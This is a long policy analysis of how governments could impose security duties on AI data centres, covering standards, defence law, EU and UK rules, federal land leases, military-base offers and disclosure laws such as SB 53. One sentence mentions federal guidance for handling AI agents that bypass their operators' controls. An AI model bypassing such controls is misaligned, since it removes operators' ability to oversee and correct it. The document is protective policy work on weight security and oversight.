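The European standards body ETSI has moved closer to firm requirements. According to Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms*, ETSI's specification TS 104 033 forbids remote access to the most powerful administrator accounts and calls for support for secure start-up. Tenants who share a chip should not be able to access each other's work, and training should be able to resume after a cyberattack. The specification also provides for a verifiable record of how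 each model was developed and trained. It would be easier to audit than the NIST draft, but it covers only the computing platform, so a government would still have to write its own rules for walls, guards and construction crews.

### How a baseline becomes binding

Guidance from NIST is voluntary for private companies until a contract or regulation refers to it. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, explains that federal purchasing rules and FedRAMP, the US government's approval scheme for cloud services, already require contractors to apply NIST SP 800-53. The firm expects that NIST's AI draft could become mandatory in the same way once it is finished. Newer federal guidance has so far stayed voluntary, including the ten practices that ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes for handling AI agents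 that bypass their operators' controls.

Congress has ordered one agency, the Department of Defense, to go further. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), part of the annual defence act that became law on 18 December 2025, requires the Secretary of Defense to create a framework for the physical security and cybersecurity of AI that the department acquires. The Secretary must then amend purchasing rules so that contractors have to follow it. The framework covers model weights, training data and methods, and it also applies to companies that only store or host the technology for the department.

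Section 1513 also sets graduated duties. They must be proportionate to the harm that theft or tampering would cause, and the strictest tier must offer protection similar to that of national security systems, the networks the US government uses for intelligence, military command and classified work. The department must draw on NIST's publications and extend its existing certification scheme for contractors. The section appears not to cover a site that trains a model the department never acquires, even if the site is on federal land.

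Section 1513 sets no deadline for the framework or the contract rules. Its only deadline is for a progress report to the defence committees of Congress, due within 180 days of enactment, or by 16 June 2026. The section does not require the department to publish the report, so outsiders may be unable to tell whether it met the deadline. Contractors have no obligations under the section until the department changes its rules or takes similar action.

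Section 6601 of the same act concerns stronger attackers. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), it directs the head of the National Security Agency to develop guidance on defending AI against theft or sabotage by foreign states. In April 2026 the Service cited no finished guidance. The guidance could supply the requirements for a later stage, but another rule would have to make them compulsory.

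The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to adequately protect both the models and their physical infrastructure. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies one way to show that they comply. Signatories name the attackers they intend to stop, who must include outside criminals and insiders, so the minimum is close to SL3. They also keep track of the devices that store the weights. Signing the code is voluntary, but the Act's duties are binding, and the European Commission can enforce them with fines from 2 August 2026.

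Britain has chosen to regulate the data-centre operator. The government declared data centres critical national infrastructure in September 2024, and in November 2025 it introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to bring them under existing network-security regulations. As introduced, the bill covered sites with a capacity of at least one megawatt, or ten megawatts if a company runs the site only for itself. Operators would have to manage security risks and report serious incidents, and later regulations would set much of the detail. A very large AI site would easily meet the size threshold, but the duties are general and none are specific to model weights.

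A country could combine the European and British approaches. The European duty applies to the model wherever it is held, while the British one applies to the building whatever its tenants do there. Neither puts much direct pressure on the construction firm, which may have finished its work before the operator or the AI company comes under any duty.

### A staged rule for one site

A hypothetical site has four halls on leased public land. The developer expects chips for the first hall on 1 October 2027 and the first protected weights on 1 January 2028. The government could attach duties to those two events and to a later one, when a model reaches a capability threshold. Such a threshold is a test result that marks a model as much more dangerous or more valuable to steal, for example because it can do most of an AI researcher's job.

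| Stage | Main duties | Who owes them | If they are unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before chips arrive | Search the hall, record who installed what, and leave room for shielding and separate cable routes | Developer and builder | The supplier keeps the chips |
| Before weights arrive | Put SL3 controls in place and list everyone who can read the weights | Operator and AI company | The hall runs only test jobs |
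| Before a model crosses the threshold | Reduce the access list, limit outgoing data in hardware and add protection against states | AI company and operator | Training pauses |

Outside testers could check the second stage by trying to steal a worthless file as large as the real weights. If they succeeded, the operator would learn of the weakness before any real weights were at risk.

If the SL3 controls take twelve months, the operator has to start by 1 January 2027, nine months before the first chip arrives. If they take six, it has to start by 1 July 2027, when the hall may still be under construction. At that point it can screen staff, write access rules and choose software, but it can't run tests on the actual cluster until October, which leaves three months for testing and fixing any problems.

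The capability threshold is harder to handle because a model in training crosses it inside the hall, with its weights already there. Suppose the company tests the model every three months and the operator needs six months to tighten security. A model that crossed the line just after one test could go unnoticed until the next, and then remain under the old protection while the work went on:

3 months until the next test + 6 months to tighten security = 9 months

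The rule would therefore need a warning threshold set about nine months of expected progress below the real one. Nobody can forecast AI progress that precisely, so the margin should be generous. If the later stage were the isolated network that Thiergart and colleagues propose for SL5, six months would be an ambitious assumption for completing it.

The amount of computing used in training is easier to predict, and the EU's AI Act uses it as a trigger. The Act presumes systemic risk once training takes more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and a company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass that threshold. A site could use a similar trigger before a run begins. But as research methods improve, a fixed threshold would miss a growing number of capable models unless someone revised it. A sensible rule might use computing to decide which runs need close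 testing, and the test results to decide how much protection each run needs.

Each later hall would go through the first two stages separately. Before connecting a new hall to the first, the operator would also have to recheck the network and equipment that the two halls share.

### Whether the later stages would be enforced

Critics can reasonably doubt that a government would ever enforce the third stage. By then the site would be earning money, public bodies might depend on it, and a pause in training could cost millions of dollars a day. Enforcing the first two stages would only delay an opening, which is much easier for an official to order.

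Companies' promises show how vague a later stage can be. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examines one developer's pledge to adopt measures from RAND's report "if and when" it sees evidence that its models are proficient in certain dangerous areas. The developer said its controls would make theft extremely difficult for non-state attackers "and eventually state-level actors", but it gave no measurable level of protection, and the assessment scored it zero on that point. A law with the same wording would be just as hard to enforce.

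Government timetables can slip as well. The US defence department published the first version of its contractor certification scheme in January 2020 but did not begin phasing it into contracts generally until November 2025. Section 1513 builds on that scheme and tells the Secretary to weigh the benefits of security against the cost of slowing AI development. That instruction is reasonable, but any future Secretary could use it to justify delaying the stricter tier. Existing laws can also lapse. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 expired in January 2026 while Congress was still considering its renewal.

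A staged rule also needs an agency to enforce it from the first day. RAND has studied how the nuclear, chemical and health-care industries came to comply with security standards, and it counts leadership and institutions among the foundations of a working regime. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) observes that the United States has not designated data centres as critical infrastructure, so no federal agency is responsible for analysing new risks to them or leading the response to an attack.

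These are strong reasons to doubt a stage that depends on a new political decision. They count for less if the original contract fixes the trigger, the test and the consequence, and if an outsider runs the test. Officials must also be willing to impose the consequence. Refusing to let the next hall open is much less drastic than closing a working one, and on a four-hall site the government could do it three times after the first hall starts work. Once the fourth hall is open, the government has no more openings to refuse, so it would need a lease or a regulator that could impose penalties on a running site.

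## The case for binding security terms in return for public land and permits

A lease can impose security duties, and penalties for neglecting them, for as long as the tenant occupies the land. A developer will accept such terms if the land, or the help that comes with it, is valuable enough. Supporters of this approach want governments to make the exchange openly, offering land, faster permits, power or finance in return for security duties. Any competitor that takes the same help would have to accept the same duties.

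### Why companies underinvest

The argument rests on two market failures that Nevo describes. Companies bear only part of the harm from a breach, and competition discourages each of them from paying for strong protection if its rivals don't. A hypothetical example shows how an offer of public land and permits could change a company's decision.

Suppose that protection against state attackers costs $200 million and prevents $1 billion of expected harm, of which $100 million would fall on the company. The spending is worthwhile for the country, but it leaves the company $100 million worse off. Now suppose the government offers a permit that lets the site open 30 days sooner. If the site earns $4.8 million a day, like the 100,000-chip cluster in the earlier example, the extra income is:

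30 days × $4.8 million = $144 million

$100 million of avoided harm + $144 million of extra income − $200 million for security = $44 million

The company now gains by accepting the terms, although running costs would reduce that gain. But a rival that received the same permit without the security duties would have an extra $200 million to spend on chips, so the terms have to be the same for every company as well as generous.

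Nevo cites what companies had promised by 2025 as evidence of underinvestment. Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. OpenAI had committed to no specific security measures or benchmarks, even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. This evidence is indirect, because companies may do more than they promise. Nevo also expects attackers to adopt new AI tools faster than defenders, who have to test and approve a tool before they rely on it. That is a reason to act early, but Nevo leaves open whether governments should require the protection, pay for it or let companies adopt it voluntarily.

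### Special Compute Zones

Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, the think tank that published Nevo's essay, proposes an ambitious version of the bargain in rebuilding.tech's *Establishing Special Compute Zones*. In each zone, the US government would help companies build clusters of at least five gigawatts, which need as much electricity as several nuclear power plants produce. The president would appoint one official to choose the zones and coordinate the agencies. Candidate sites include federal land, where local authorities have less control, and closing coal sites, which already have much of the electrical infrastructure.

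Besides providing land, the government could use the Defense Production Act, which lets a president direct industry for national defence, to move developers' orders for gas turbines, transformers and switchgear to the front of suppliers' queues. Fist notes that transformers take one to two years to arrive and that GE Vernova, the largest maker of gas turbines, is reportedly sold out beyond 2030. For a developer that already has land, this priority could be the most valuable part of the deal. The government would also lend money for new kinds of power plant and use national-security exemptions to shorten environmental reviews.

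In return, companies would have to invest in protection against sophisticated attackers and coordinate with the government on putting it in place. Fist cites federal grants for electricity networks in 2009 and the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidises chip factories, as precedents for attaching such conditions to public money. Agencies would support the companies in several ways:

- They would write better security specifications and help to design the sites and the links between them.
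- Intelligence officers would advise builders and operators on how an enemy might steal from a site or sabotage it.
- A government team would test the sites by attacking them.
- A fast screening process would vet people who need access to sensitive hardware or data.
- Agencies would track and guard shipments to the sites, and help to screen devices on arrival.

Much of this would be useful during construction, and a company could not buy some of it at any price. But most items on the list are things the government would do. Fist does not name a Security Level or draft the duties a company would agree to, which are the hardest part of the bargain.

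The scheme would also affect companies that refused it, because when the government moves one buyer up the queue for turbines, the buyers it passes wait longer. The offer would therefore be harder to refuse than a lease, and harder to describe as voluntary.

### The clauses of Executive Order 14141

The Biden administration's *Executive Order 14141* (2025) set out a smaller version of the bargain. It directed the Secretaries of Defense and Energy each to look for at least three federal sites for "frontier" data centres, which could train models at or beyond the state of the art. Developers would own the buildings and pay fair market value for the land. President Trump revoked the order in July 2025, before the Energy Department had invited any bids, but its clauses remain a useful model for a lease.

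Each bidder had to submit a plan of proposed security measures with its bid, including rules on which people and materials could enter the site. The order defined these measures to cover threats to a site's operation and the integrity of its data, as well as unauthorised access, so a plan had to address sabotage and tampering as well as theft. The departments were to close bidding within 30 days of opening it, which gave bidders little time to work out access rules for an unfamiliar site.

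When choosing winners, the Secretaries had to consider the proposed security measures and whether the bidder could carry them out. This was one of 16 unranked selection criteria in the order, along with others such as finance, labour standards and energy efficiency.

The order placed the main duty in the lease or contract, which had to require developers to follow technical standards for cyber, supply-chain and physical security. The protection expressly covered model weights that anyone developed, used or stored at the site. A leaseholder would therefore have needed matching terms in its contracts with builders and AI companies. NIST and its AI Safety Institute, which tested advanced models, were to choose from existing standards. The institute also had to write new security guidelines for training and running frontier models, but the order set no deadline for either task.

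The lease terms also required developers to report who was investing in the construction, ownership or operation of the site, and in the models that ran there. Developers had to limit the involvement of any investor whom the Secretaries considered a security risk. A separate term required owners and operators to work with the AI Safety Institute on evaluating the models at the site. A landlord could have used those evaluations to tell when a model had become dangerous enough to need stronger protection.

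Finally, the Secretary of Defense had one year to issue regulations with heightened safeguards and penalties for sites on Defense Department land, and had to review them annually. The Energy Department was to impose substantially the same rules on its own sites, as far as the law allowed. The regulations would have let officials punish a breach without ending a lease. However, they were to cover the protection of computing hardware, and weights were not mentioned. They were also to draw on the strictest FedRAMP standards, which are for cloud services.

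The order left the Secretaries considerable discretion. The clauses on bids, selection and leases applied only as far as they served national defence, national security or the public interest. A Secretary who thought a security term would delay a vital project had grounds to leave it out.

The order's timetable shows how little time there was to settle the details:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 28 February 2025 | Departments identify possible sites |
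| 31 March 2025 | Bidding opens, for no more than 30 days |
| 30 June 2025 | Departments announce winners and finish the leasing framework |
| 1 January 2026 | Target for starting construction |
| 14 January 2026 | Security regulations due |
| 31 December 2027 | Target for operating at full capacity |

The regulations were due 13 days after the target date for starting construction. A developer on schedule would have chosen a layout and begun work before seeing them. Later revisions could have added software controls or staff vetting without much trouble, but a new rule on shielding or cable routes would have meant changing a building already under construction.

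Fist objects that the order's security requirements were too weak to stop rivals from stealing important models. This is hard to judge because the strength of the requirements depended on a list of standards that NIST never published.

### What the Oak Ridge solicitation requires

The Department of Energy listed 16 of its sites as candidates for AI data centres and asked for comments. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, replied in *Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure on DOE Lands* (2025) that the department should develop security controls that go further than commercial standards. In July 2025 the department chose four sites, all with a nuclear history: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina.

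The Department of Energy's *Request for Proposal No. DE-ORR-0037830* (2025) for Oak Ridge requires every bidder to submit a Security Plan that deals with cyber, physical and supply-chain risks. The department expects to refine the plan with the winner, "based on existing standards", and to review security throughout the lease. If it finds a new risk, it can demand further measures, and if a serious risk remains, it can terminate the lease.

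These are real powers, and they outlast construction. But the clause is less specific than the one in the Biden order. It names no standard or class of attacker and does not mention model weights, so a bidder cannot tell whether the department expects protection against criminals or against states.

Bidders also have little reason to compete on security. The Security Plan is one of 17 elements in the project plan, which shares the lowest rank among the five selection factors. The bidder's finances and the return to the government rank highest. The department could still reject an unsafe bid, but a bidder might gain little by proposing SL4 rather than SL2.

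Federal land may be unguarded. The two areas offered at Oak Ridge had no access restrictions of their own. One lies outside the national laboratory's fence and has a state highway running through it. The other is next to a museum and a visitor centre that are open daily, and it shares internal roads with its neighbours. The tenant must pay for a department-approved type of perimeter fence wherever the department considers one necessary.

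The solicitation subjects construction to the department's security requirements but does not list them. It also bans structures and activities that would harm the security of the site, which seems to protect the laboratory from the tenant more than it protects the tenant's models. Government staff and agents may enter at reasonable times, and at any time in an emergency. This access helps with inspection but would conflict with the SL5 draft's rule that specially vetted staff escort everyone else in the most protected areas. A lease for a facility with such areas would need to specify how inspectors and emergency crews enter them.

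The terms on foreign ownership are much more exact. A bidder must be a US-organised company with a physical place of business in the country and majority domestic ownership and control. It must disclose the foreign connections of nearly every project participant and update the disclosure within 15 business days of learning of a change. The department can require a person or company to leave the project, and nobody can appeal against its decision. An appendix lists optional clauses requiring advance notice of new directors, debts to lenders from countries of concern and certain equipment changes, and negotiators decide which to include in the lease.

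The contrast probably arose because the department already had definitions, forms and reviewers for foreign influence from its research funding, but no comparable system for judging how well model weights are protected.

The transaction is also a property deal. Federal purchasing rules can impose security standards on contractors, but they do not apply to a company merely because it rents federal land. Doran, Morton and colleagues (2026), in *Legal and Regulatory Considerations for Data Center Development on Federal Land*, explain that the rules do apply if the government buys computing from the site. The purchase contract can then require incident reports, audits and a cybersecurity certificate. If the government is only the landlord, it needs to put equivalent duties in the lease.

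### The other three sites

Under the Idaho, Paducah and Savannah River solicitations, the developer finances, builds, runs and eventually removes the facility, and the Department of Energy does not promise to buy anything from it. Perkins Coie's *Department of Energy Solicits Proposals for AI Data Centers and Co-located Power* compares these three solicitations and a fourth.

| Site | Land on offer | Main published security terms | Progress |
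|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | 44,000 acres prioritised for rapid use | "Secure" infrastructure is a stated aim | Applications closed 7 November 2025; department planned to choose by 19 December |
| Oak Ridge | About 245 acres | Security plan, majority US ownership, continuing reviews | Bids closed 1 December 2025 |
| Paducah | About 785 acres | Security plan, majority US ownership, consent for foreign transfers | Offers closed 30 January 2026 |
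| Savannah River | 3,103 acres, of which the department expects to lease 250 to 450 | Security evaluation before any lease | Amentum selected for negotiations on 20 July 2026 |

For Idaho, *DOE Opportunity to Lease INL Land for AI Data Centers* (McDonald, Greenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes secure computing capacity as one of the Department of Energy's objectives. It covers lease periods, project forms and financing in some detail, but mentions no specific security duty.

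Paducah's terms resemble Oak Ridge's. The procurement website Sweetspot summarises the Department of Energy's *Commercial AI & Energy Generation Infrastructure Program Request for Offer* as requiring a security plan and a check on foreign connections, separate from the technical review. A tenant needs written consent before it transfers any rights to a company under foreign influence. Even before anyone had made an offer, only US citizens with government identification could join the site tour in December 2025. Security is not a separate criterion in the technical review, which gives equal weight to the project's chances of success, the bidder's experience, its finances, and regulation and siting.

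The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains US nuclear weapons, is running the bidding for data centers at Savannah River. When it invited proposals, NNSA (2025) said it would judge them on technological readiness, financial viability and permitting plans, without mentioning security. Bidding closed on 5 December, and the site's field manager said the following month that the department was still assessing proposals, according to Salem, in *RFP for Savannah River data centers closed, proposals being assessed*.

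In July, NNSA (2026) chose Amentum, an engineering and government-services contractor, to negotiate a phased lease. The project would combine a one-gigawatt data centre with about two gigawatts of on-site generation, using natural gas at first and nuclear power later. The selection was not a final award, and any lease remained subject to safety and security evaluations. The selection came more than six months after the Biden order's target date for starting construction.

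Amentum does not develop leading AI models, so another company would probably own the weights at Savannah River. NNSA's lease would not bind that company directly. At Oak Ridge, the department can refuse any sublease or transfer, and a similar power at Savannah River would let NNSA turn away an AI company that had not accepted the security terms. Under a phased lease, NNSA could also withhold the land for the second phase until the first had passed its security tests. NNSA's announcement did not define the phases, so it is unclear whether the negotiators intend this.

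### Who can turn the offer down

A bargain binds only developers who want what the state offers, and the Energy Department's offer is fairly modest. Hogan Lovells' *DOE opens the door to AI data centers and energy projects* reports from the Idaho industry day that developers would get no access to the department's own electricity network, water rights or fibre connections. Projects must be viable without federal money, though developers can apply separately for federal loans.

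Faster permits might make up for some of this. Department officials said they would liberally use exemptions from full environmental review at Idaho. But the law firm Perkins Coie sees no sign of substantial permitting exemptions in the terms of the solicitations, and doubts that the ambitious construction schedules will hold without them. Doran and colleagues, also at the firm, warn that federal land might even be slower and harder to develop than the industry needs. At Oak Ridge, the tenant also has to restore the land when the lease ends.

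A company that already has private land and a grid connection can therefore decline the security terms without losing much. It could spend on chips what its rivals on public land spent on guards and inspections. The pressure Nevo describes would remain, and the companies least willing to pay for security would have the most reason to stay on private land.

The state could persuade more companies to accept security terms by offering more in return. Fist's priority orders for turbines and transformers would matter to almost anyone building at this scale, whoever owned the land. Without such an offer, the state needs a general law to reach the companies that decline. In the meantime, leases let officials test security terms on a few sites before applying them to a whole industry.

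### Writing terms before the standards exist

The phrase "existing standards" in the Oak Ridge solicitation is a weak basis for security obligations, because the Foundation for American Innovation found that the main existing standards were not designed for AI training. A tenant could argue that an ordinary commercial security plan meets the requirement. The department could then demand additional measures, but the tenant and its lenders have no way to estimate their cost. Lenders tend to charge more for open-ended risks or ask for the clauses that create them to be removed.

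The Oak Ridge security clause also lacks fines or other penalties short of termination. Officials would be as reluctant to end the lease of a working site as to close a working hall, so a tenant might reasonably expect the department to tolerate a moderate breach. Federal fraud law fills part of this gap. Doran and colleagues note that developers who give the government inaccurate information may face liability under the False Claims Act or exclusion from federal contracts. That would deter a company from lying about its security but would not punish it for admitting that its security was poor.

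There may be more time to fix these problems than the Biden order allowed. The department expects projects to spend 6 to 18 months on development and one to two years on construction. If a developer signed a lease on 1 January 2027, the facility would open between July 2028 and July 2030 on those estimates. Standards bodies could finish a good deal of work in that time, and the lease could require the tenant to adopt the results by set dates.

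Such a lease might require SL3 controls before any protected weights arrive and name a building standard before the design is final. It could set fines for a breach and delay the next phase of land until the tenant fixed the problem. These terms would survive a change of president better than an executive order, because the government could not simply revoke the tenant's obligations and would have to agree to any changes.

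Long leases make it especially important that security terms can be updated. Doran and colleagues report that recent Army solicitations allow data centres on military bases for up to 50 years. No standard written today will stay adequate for that long. A lease could let the government add requirements every few years, with a cap on what the tenant must spend on each revision. The cap would let lenders price the risk, but the public would have to pay any cost above it.

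## The case for building fast under mostly voluntary standards

Opponents of binding terms want governments to get large domestic sites built as quickly as possible and to leave most security decisions to the companies that run them. US federal policy has roughly followed this approach since July 2025. Supporters regard speed as part of security because they think a country with a large lead in computing power is safer even if some of its models are stolen.

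### Why speed might improve security

Suppose a rival state copies a leading model but has only a tenth of the victim's chips. It can run only about a tenth as many copies, so it gets far less research or software from the theft, and it falls behind again when the victim trains a better model. Waldemar Szlezak of the investment firm KKR gave a commercial version of this view in the U.S. Army's *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers* (2026), saying that leadership in AI would depend largely on who could build fastest. KKR makes money from data centres, so he has a financial interest in that view. But the Biden order, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), shared part of the premise, arguing that building AI at home would help keep powerful systems from adversaries and avoid dependence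 on other countries' infrastructure.

The argument is weaker for a model that is dangerous even when only a few copies are running. An attacker who wants help with one biological weapon may need only those few, and a large lead in chips does not prevent the attacker from running them.

Supporters also worry that delay will push sites abroad. A developer facing a year of security approvals in one country could build in another, where its own government has far less say over security. A strict rule could then leave the model less secure than a lenient one. Little direct evidence shows that security duties have this effect. According to Mother Jones, the Army made a related argument against a proposed ban on Chinese-built parts, but it warned that investors would leave Army land, not the country.

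Waiting can also cost more than the protection itself. If the 100,000-chip cluster in the earlier example earns $4.8 million a day, a 90-day wait for an inspector costs:

90 days × $4.8 million = $432 million

That is more than twice the $200 million cost of protection against states in the same example. A company might therefore accept the guards and the shielding but still object to the approval process. A government could address much of that objection by setting deadlines for its own inspectors.

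Operators know which programs need the weights and which machines they can isolate without stopping a training run, while an official may have to guess. Rules also go out of date. Even the SL5 Task Force has not settled how much shielding a rack needs, so a figure written into law today could easily be wrong. These are good reasons for governments not to prescribe methods, but they could still require a result, such as stopping a test theft, and let operators choose the method.

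### What the July 2025 order removed

President Trump signed Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), on 23 July 2025. Section 4 revoked the Biden order. The new order supports data centres that need more than 100 megawatts of new electricity, projects with at least $500 million of committed investment, and others that officials choose. These projects can receive loans, grants, tax incentives and government promises to buy their output. The order also speeds up environmental reviews.

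Tim Fist's Special Compute Zones would have offered similar help in exchange for security duties. The July order attaches no such duties to its help, so it does nothing about the underinvestment Nevo describes.

| Security term in the Biden order | In the July 2025 order | Partial substitutes elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Bidders submit a security plan | Absent | The Energy Department and the Army ask for plans in their own solicitations |
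| Leases impose security standards that cover model weights | Absent | Oak Ridge plans must follow unnamed "existing standards" |
| Developers cooperate with government testing of models | Absent | A June 2026 order sets up voluntary access to models |
| Developers report investors and exclude risky ones | Absent | Ownership rules at Oak Ridge and Paducah |
| Regulations protect hardware, with penalties | Absent | Section 1513 may cover some sites that serve the Defense Department |

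The July order mentions security in only a few places. A project can qualify for help because it "protects national security", and agencies must consider national security when they list available funding. Leases on military land are "subject to security and force protection considerations". Force protection means keeping troops and bases safe, so that clause could justify turning away a tenant who endangered the base, but it doesn't require the tenant to protect a model.

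The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) justified the revocation by citing the Biden order's diversity and climate requirements. That reason does not apply to the security clauses, so a later order could restore them without reopening the dispute over the rest.

### The Action Plan's approach to private sites

The administration published its AI Action Plan on the same day. The text in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) tells defence, homeland security and intelligence agencies to "collaborate" with leading developers so that companies can protect their work from hackers and disloyal staff. It also calls for a centre for critical infrastructure operators to share information about AI threats. Its firmest language on private sites is that their equipment should be free of technology from foreign adversaries.

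The plan calls for new technical standards for high-security AI data centres that can resist attacks by the most capable states, but it places them under a heading about military and intelligence use. This leaves a gap, because a company that supplies a model to a classified site normally keeps the original weights on its own machines, and a spy could target those instead of the classified copy. Agencies could close much of the gap by letting private operators adopt the new standards, or by requiring suppliers to protect every copy of a model to the same level.

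A second order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), continued the voluntary approach in June 2026. It directs agencies to design a framework that lets developers give the government early access to models with advanced cyber abilities, for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests. The order requires security conditions for this access, including controls on insiders, but it does not require developers to meet matching conditions at their own data centres.

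The June order also states that its section on models does not authorise mandatory licensing for developing or releasing them, but that wording does not mention the security of buildings. A landlord could require stronger protection once the agency had used the classified test to designate a model on the site, though developers might then be less willing to volunteer their models for testing.

### Leases on military land

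The armed forces have become the most active in offering land under this policy. Between October 2025 and November 2026, the Army and Air Force offered land at 19 installations, two of them twice.

| Offer | Land | Published security terms |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force, October 2025 | Five bases in Arizona, California, Georgia, New Jersey and Tennessee | A separate perimeter where feasible; otherwise workers must meet the base's requirements |
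| Army, January 2026 | Fort Bliss and Fort Hood in Texas, Fort Bragg in North Carolina, Dugway Proving Ground in Utah | A plan for cyber, physical and supply-chain risks |
| Air Force, April 2026 | Three installations in Alaska | Compliance with security standards for information technology and telecommunications |
| Army, November 2026 | Nine installations, including Fort Hood and Fort Bragg again | The developer manages security |

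In March 2026 the Army chose Carlyle, an investment firm, to develop about 1,384 acres at Fort Bliss, and CyrusOne, a data-centre company owned by KKR and BlackRock funds, to develop about 1,201 acres at Dugway. The companies will pay for, build, run and eventually remove the facilities. The Army expects Fort Bliss to begin operating in fiscal year 2027, which ends on 30 September 2027, and Dugway two years later. The March selections only opened exclusive negotiations, and the Army's announcement listed no security terms. In May, Escobar (2026), a member of Congress, wrote to the Army Secretary about El Paso residents' concerns over the Fort Bliss project, including its security implications.

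The Army's original request required each bidder to propose a security plan, according to DefenseScoop's *Army looks to lease out land on 4 military installations*. The notice in the U.S. Army's *Enhanced Use Lease for Commercial Data Centers* (2026) gives the objective as maximising the Army's financial return over a 50-year lease, and requires bidders to accept the main lease terms as written. Fixed terms can be good for security because a developer cannot negotiate away an inconvenient clause, but only if the Army wrote strong clauses into the lease.

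Neither Carlyle nor CyrusOne develops leading AI models. As at Savannah River, the lease would therefore have to pass security duties down to whichever company owned the weights.

The Army may have another way to impose security rules. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the Army will receive a dedicated share of each site's computing power for weapons systems and decision-making. Section 1513's security rules will apply to AI that the Defense Department acquires, but lawyers would have to settle whether computing received as rent counts as an acquisition. Even if it does, the rules might cover only the Army's share of the machines and not the commercial halls next door.

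A data centre on military land may still be outside the base's security perimeter. The U.S. Air Force will try to move the base fence so that builders and operators can reach the site without passing through base security, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Frequently Asked Questions*. This speeds up construction and keeps thousands of outsiders off the base, but the tenant may have to provide its own guards and checks. The Air Force expects these sites to serve mainly commercial customers and does not promise to use them itself.

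The November offer makes the division of labour clearer. EconoTimes' *Army Opens Nine Sites to Power and Data Center Proposals* (2026) lists security among the developer's tasks, along with financing, construction and maintenance. The Army is much more exact about electricity. *Washington is offering prime military land to tech developers* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the developer must be able to keep the base running for 14 days if the public grid fails. The Army could still add a similar clause naming a class of attacker that the site must withstand, since bids are not due until 18 January 2027.

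The July order contained no security rules, yet nearly six months passed before the Army's first request for proposals, and another ten weeks before it chose Carlyle and CyrusOne. Officials could have drafted detailed security terms during those eight months without delaying either step, though inspections and shielding could still slow construction later.

### Disclosure as a middle course

A government that does not want to set security levels can still require companies to publish their own. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, takes this approach with developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Each must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it secures unreleased model weights against theft or tampering by insiders and outsiders.

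The company must then follow its framework and may not make materially false statements about it. If it makes a significant change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and explain why. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish frameworks that cover the security of their models. They must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

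Both laws leave the most important choices to the company. It decides which attackers to defend against, how strong the protection should be and whether to spend on the building or the software. In California it can also redact the published version to protect trade secrets or its security. This exception is necessary because a full description would help attackers, but it limits what readers can learn.

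California's reporting rule has a larger gap, because it counts theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if the theft results in death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service quietly copied a model and used it for research, the theft would probably not trigger a report.

The penalties also encourage companies to promise less. A company risks a $1 million fine if it promises protection against state attackers and fails to provide it, but no fine if it promises protection only against amateurs and provides it. In the earlier example, protection against state attackers would cost 200 times the maximum fine for one violation. Disclosure therefore works mostly through embarrassment and through customers, investors and officials who read the documents and act on them.

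Federal policy may discourage states from going further. The Action Plan tells agencies to consider a state's AI rules when they award certain funds, although it also says the federal government should not interfere with prudent state laws.

### When a company weakens its promise

A disclosure rule leaves much undecided, as the security policies that three leading developers published in 2025 show. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework used RAND's scale. It recommended the SL2 target that Nevo criticised, and SL4 for a model that could fully automate AI research. It presented these levels as advice for the whole industry, on the grounds that one company's security achieves much less if its rivals do not match it.

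Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy named classes of attacker instead. ASL-3, the standard Anthropic applied to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, was meant to stop criminals and most other non-state groups, but not states that specifically targeted the company. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework described general kinds of control, such as restricted access, without using RAND's levels. A buyer could not rank the three companies' security from these documents because each used a different measure.

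Anthropic changed its standard about a week before applying it. The revision removed sophisticated insiders from the attackers ASL-3 had to stop, although RAND's SL3 includes insiders. Anthropic had published the change, so outside researchers were able to notice and criticise it. The company released the model as planned, and no regulator had the power to object. SB 53 would now require the company to explain a change of that size, but it could wait up to 30 days after making the change.

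OpenAI's framework allowed the company to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to announce any such change and to remain more careful than the rival. Even so, one careless company could lead another to lower its standards, which is the competitive problem that binding terms are supposed to solve.

### Whether customers and insurers can check

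Voluntary standards could work without a regulator if buyers rewarded the companies that met them. An ordinary customer sees only a model's answers and cannot tell from them who can copy the weights. A bank or a government department can ask for an audit certificate, but the common schemes rely on the general standards that the Foundation for American Innovation criticised. A large buyer could negotiate its own inspection, but it would care most about its own data, because the theft of a model does not necessarily harm the customers who use it.

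Insurers have specialists and a financial reason to examine a company's security closely. But an insurer cares about the losses it would have to pay, which in the earlier example are the company's $100 million. It would have reason to demand security spending up to that amount, but protection against state attackers would cost twice as much. It would also struggle to set a fair premium while companies can keep most thefts secret.

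The Army is better placed than either because it owns the land, will reportedly use some of the machines, and employs people whose job is to break into networks. It could ask them to attempt a test theft in each new hall, and refuse to put its own work there until the attempt failed.

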